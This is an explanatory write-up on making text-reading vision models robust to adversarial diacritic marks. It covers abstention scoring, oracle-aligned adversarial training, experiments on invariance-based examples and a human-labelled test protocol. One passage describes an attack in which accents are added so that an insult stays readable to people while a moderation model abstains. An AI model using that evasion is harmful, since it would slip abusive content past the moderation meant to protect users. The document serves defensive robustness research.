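The training also has to make guessing costly. Suppose a correct transcription scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong transcription scores −c. A model with probability p of being right expects p − c(1 − p) from answering, so it should answer only if

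p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 4, the model should answer only when at least 80% likely to be right. This discourages guessing but doesn't stop the model from correctly reading text that people can't see. For content moderation, where it matters what users saw, the training target has to follow readers' judgement even if the model could recover the word.

Models can also learn to abstain for the wrong reason. If every heavily marked training image has the target "illegible", the model may learn to abstain whenever an image has many marks. An attacker could then hide an insult from a moderation system by adding accents that leave it readable to people. To prevent this, the training set needs heavily marked text that people can read, as well as text that becomes illegible after only a few marks.

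The illegible words should also appear on pages with other text. When Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read one highlighted word, it sometimes returned a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. On a page about a keto-diet audiobook, for example, it answered "keto" when the original word was "health". Training on isolated illegible words wouldn't correct that mistake.

### Changing the target at large budgets

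Some images lie between two readings, so neither the old label nor a new one fits well. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, tried softer training targets for such images. In one example, a photograph of a frog looks partly like a deer after changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, but standard adversarial training still requires the answer "frog". When they doubled the maximum pixel change used in training with one standard method, from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 81% to 65%.

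Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, uses ordinary targets up to three-quarters of the full budget. Beyond that, it alternates between two steps:

- To allow for a changing label, a program finds a damaging change δ̂ at a large budget and cuts it back to a smaller change δ̃. The target for the smaller change is α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ̂), a mixture of the model's answers for the original and the more heavily altered image.
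- To find changes that keep the label, the search maximises L(f(x′), y) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′). LPIPS estimates how different two images look to people by comparing a network's internal features. The target is the model's answer for the original image.

Suppose a model gives "pena" a probability of 95% on the clean image and 20% on a heavily altered one, with the remaining probability going to "peña" in both cases. With α = 0.6, the target for an image in between is 65% "pena" and 35% "peña", so the model no longer has to be certain that the word is "pena".

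The results closest to text come from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Addepalli and colleagues improved on the accuracy of a strong earlier method, from 91.9% to 94.6% on unaltered images and from 35.5% to 39.2% under attacks of up to 12/255. They chose that limit because attacks within it usually leave the label intact. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, about two points on a similar test with their smallest network.

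We can't tell from these figures whether invariance errors fell. Addepalli and colleagues list following a changed label as an ideal goal, but leave it out of their evaluation because human labels are expensive. Their method also uses the model's own answer in place of human judgement. If a model already ignores the change, it will still answer "frog" at the large budget, and the softened target will be "frog" too. The method may therefore fail on the models with the most invariance errors.

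For combining marks, the developer would have to adapt both steps. A mark can't be scaled down like a pixel change, but the developer could use two marks from a damaging set of five as the smaller change. A legibility predictor could replace LPIPS. It would also make sense to vary a pixel budget with contrast, because Addepalli and colleagues' examples suggest that smaller changes are enough to alter the correct label of a low-contrast image. Faint grey print would then get a smaller budget than black print.

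### Training on both kinds of error

The most direct evidence on whether one model can reduce both errors comes from experiments on single digits. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) used Tramèr and colleagues' program to make 500 altered digits and had ten people label them. They added these images to adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, then tested the network on 100 invariance-based examples that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

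| Training | Correct on unaltered digits | Correct on sensitivity-based examples | Correct on invariance-based examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Compared with adversarial training alone, training on both kinds of adversarial example cut the error rate on invariance-based examples from 42.1% to 29.0% but nearly doubled it on sensitivity-based ones, from 11.1% to 21.0%. Going by the table, training on both gives the best overall score if invariance-based examples make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks.

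A larger training set might give a better compromise. The program made 1,000 new sensitivity-based examples in each round but reused the same 500 invariance-based ones. The test sets also had only 100 images for each kind of error, so differences of around ten points are uncertain.

When Rauter and colleagues trained the ordinary network on invariance-based examples with the program's own labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, compared with 95.0% when people labeled the examples. This is a reason not to assume that a mark has changed a word in a text just because a program added it for that purpose.

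### A test with three groups

Any of these remedies needs a test that keeps three kinds of text apart: legible and unchanged, legible but changed, and illegible. A suitable protocol could look like this:

1. Fix the font, text size, canvas and screen, and recruit readers who resemble the people the system serves.
2. Make some marked strings by searching for marks that fool the model, and others by looking for marks that change what people read. Include names, codes and single words as well as sentences.
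3. Ask several people to transcribe each image. Let them type accents or answer "I can't read this", and include clean text as a baseline. Don't show anyone the clean and marked versions of the same string.
4. Assign an image to a group if at least 70% of its readers agree on the original text, on the same new text, or that they can't read it. Report how many images fit no group.
5. Score the model's output against the readers' verdict, separately for each group. Count abstentions as correct only for illegible text.
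6. After any further training, run new searches against the updated model and have people label the new images.

The 70% rule comes from the digit experiment, and another threshold may suit text better. The test should also score unmarked words near the marked ones. When Lee and colleagues shuffled letters in a few words per page, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the other words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%.

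Evaluation programs may need changes as well. Lee and colleagues excluded documents for which a model refused to answer or returned fewer than 20 characters. That is sensible when all the text is legible, but when some of it is not, the rule could discard correct abstentions.

Consider a hypothetical test of 1,000 lines, with an undefended model and one that has had heavy adversarial training:

| Group | Lines | Undefended model correct | Heavily trained model correct |
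| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legible and unchanged | 700 | 420 (60%) | 665 (95%) |
| Legible but changed | 200 | 150 (75%) | 60 (30%) |
| Illegible | 100 | 60 (60%) | 10 (10%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 630 (63%) | 735 (73.5%) |

The usual robustness test covers only the 700 unchanged lines, where accuracy rises from 60% to 95%. Accuracy across all 1,000 lines also rises, by 10.5 points. But the trained model misreads 140 of the 200 changed lines, up from 50, and returns text for 90 of the 100 illegible ones, up from 40.

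The total rises because unchanged lines make up most of the test. If their share fell below about 57% and the other two groups stayed in a two-to-one ratio, the trained model would have the lower total. A plain average of the three percentages falls from 65% to 45%. The right weights depend on the application, so developers should report the three scores separately.

Scoring all 1,000 lines against their original text would be even more misleading. If the trained model returned the original text in all 230 of its errors on changed and illegible lines, those errors would count as correct and the model would score 89.5%.

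### Who is the human reader?

The same image can belong to different groups for different readers. A Spanish reader sees "pena" and "peña" as two words, while an English reader may type both without the tilde. Someone who doesn't know a script may be unable to transcribe even clean text in it.

Image size can matter just as much. When İncidelen and colleagues shrank their two-phrase images from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, the share of outlined phrases that people could read fell from 99.7% to zero. The share of shaded phrases they could read rose slightly, from 96.3% to 98.7%. An outlined phrase that counts as legible on a full page would therefore be illegible in a thumbnail.

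The participants had no time limit and could sit as close to the screen as they liked. Someone scrolling through comments on a phone would probably be able to make out less of the text. A person with poor eyesight may need larger text, while a clerk checking a scanned form can zoom in and compare letters.

A developer has to choose readers to suit the task. For moderation, the readers should use the same kind of device as the platform's users and read at normal speed. For medical records, a careful reader with a zoom tool is a better standard. If a system serves several groups, the developer can report results for each. Pooling a group that reads "peña" with one that reads "pena" could leave no majority, even if the members of each group all agree.

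Even similar readers sometimes disagree. In LEGIT's test data, all three annotators gave the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, two agreed for 43.6%, and all three differed for 7.3%. Seth and colleagues removed the last group, which makes the predictor easier to train and score, but an attacker can still use such images.

### Why an imperfect measure still helps

A perfect measure of legibility is unattainable for the same reason as a perfectly aligned distance, so any practical filter will make mistakes. Adversarial training tends to find these mistakes because it searches for images with a high loss, and an illegible image that the filter wrongly accepts is likely to have one.

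An imperfect filter can still remove many wrong targets. In LEGIT's test data, about 30% of the altered words were illegible, compared with 9% of those that the legibility predictor passed. The 9% would probably be higher in adversarial training, because the LEGIT words were not chosen to fool the predictor.

The developer can leave an image out of training when it is unclear whether people would still read the original text in it. This may leave the model too sensitive to some changes that leave the text readable, but an ordinary robustness test can reveal that. Keeping doubtful images with their old labels is riskier, because the resulting errors can raise the usual robustness score. It is therefore safer to make the perturbation set too small than too large.

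Rendered text is also more manageable than images in general. If the defender fixes the font and limits the number of marks, an attacker who controls only the text can produce a finite set of images from a given string. People can check every combination that uses one mark and a sample of the rest. Their corrections can then train the predictor, as annotators' answers to harder pairs did in LEGIT's later rounds. The possible images of a scanned page can't all be listed, so the developer has to rely on sampling.
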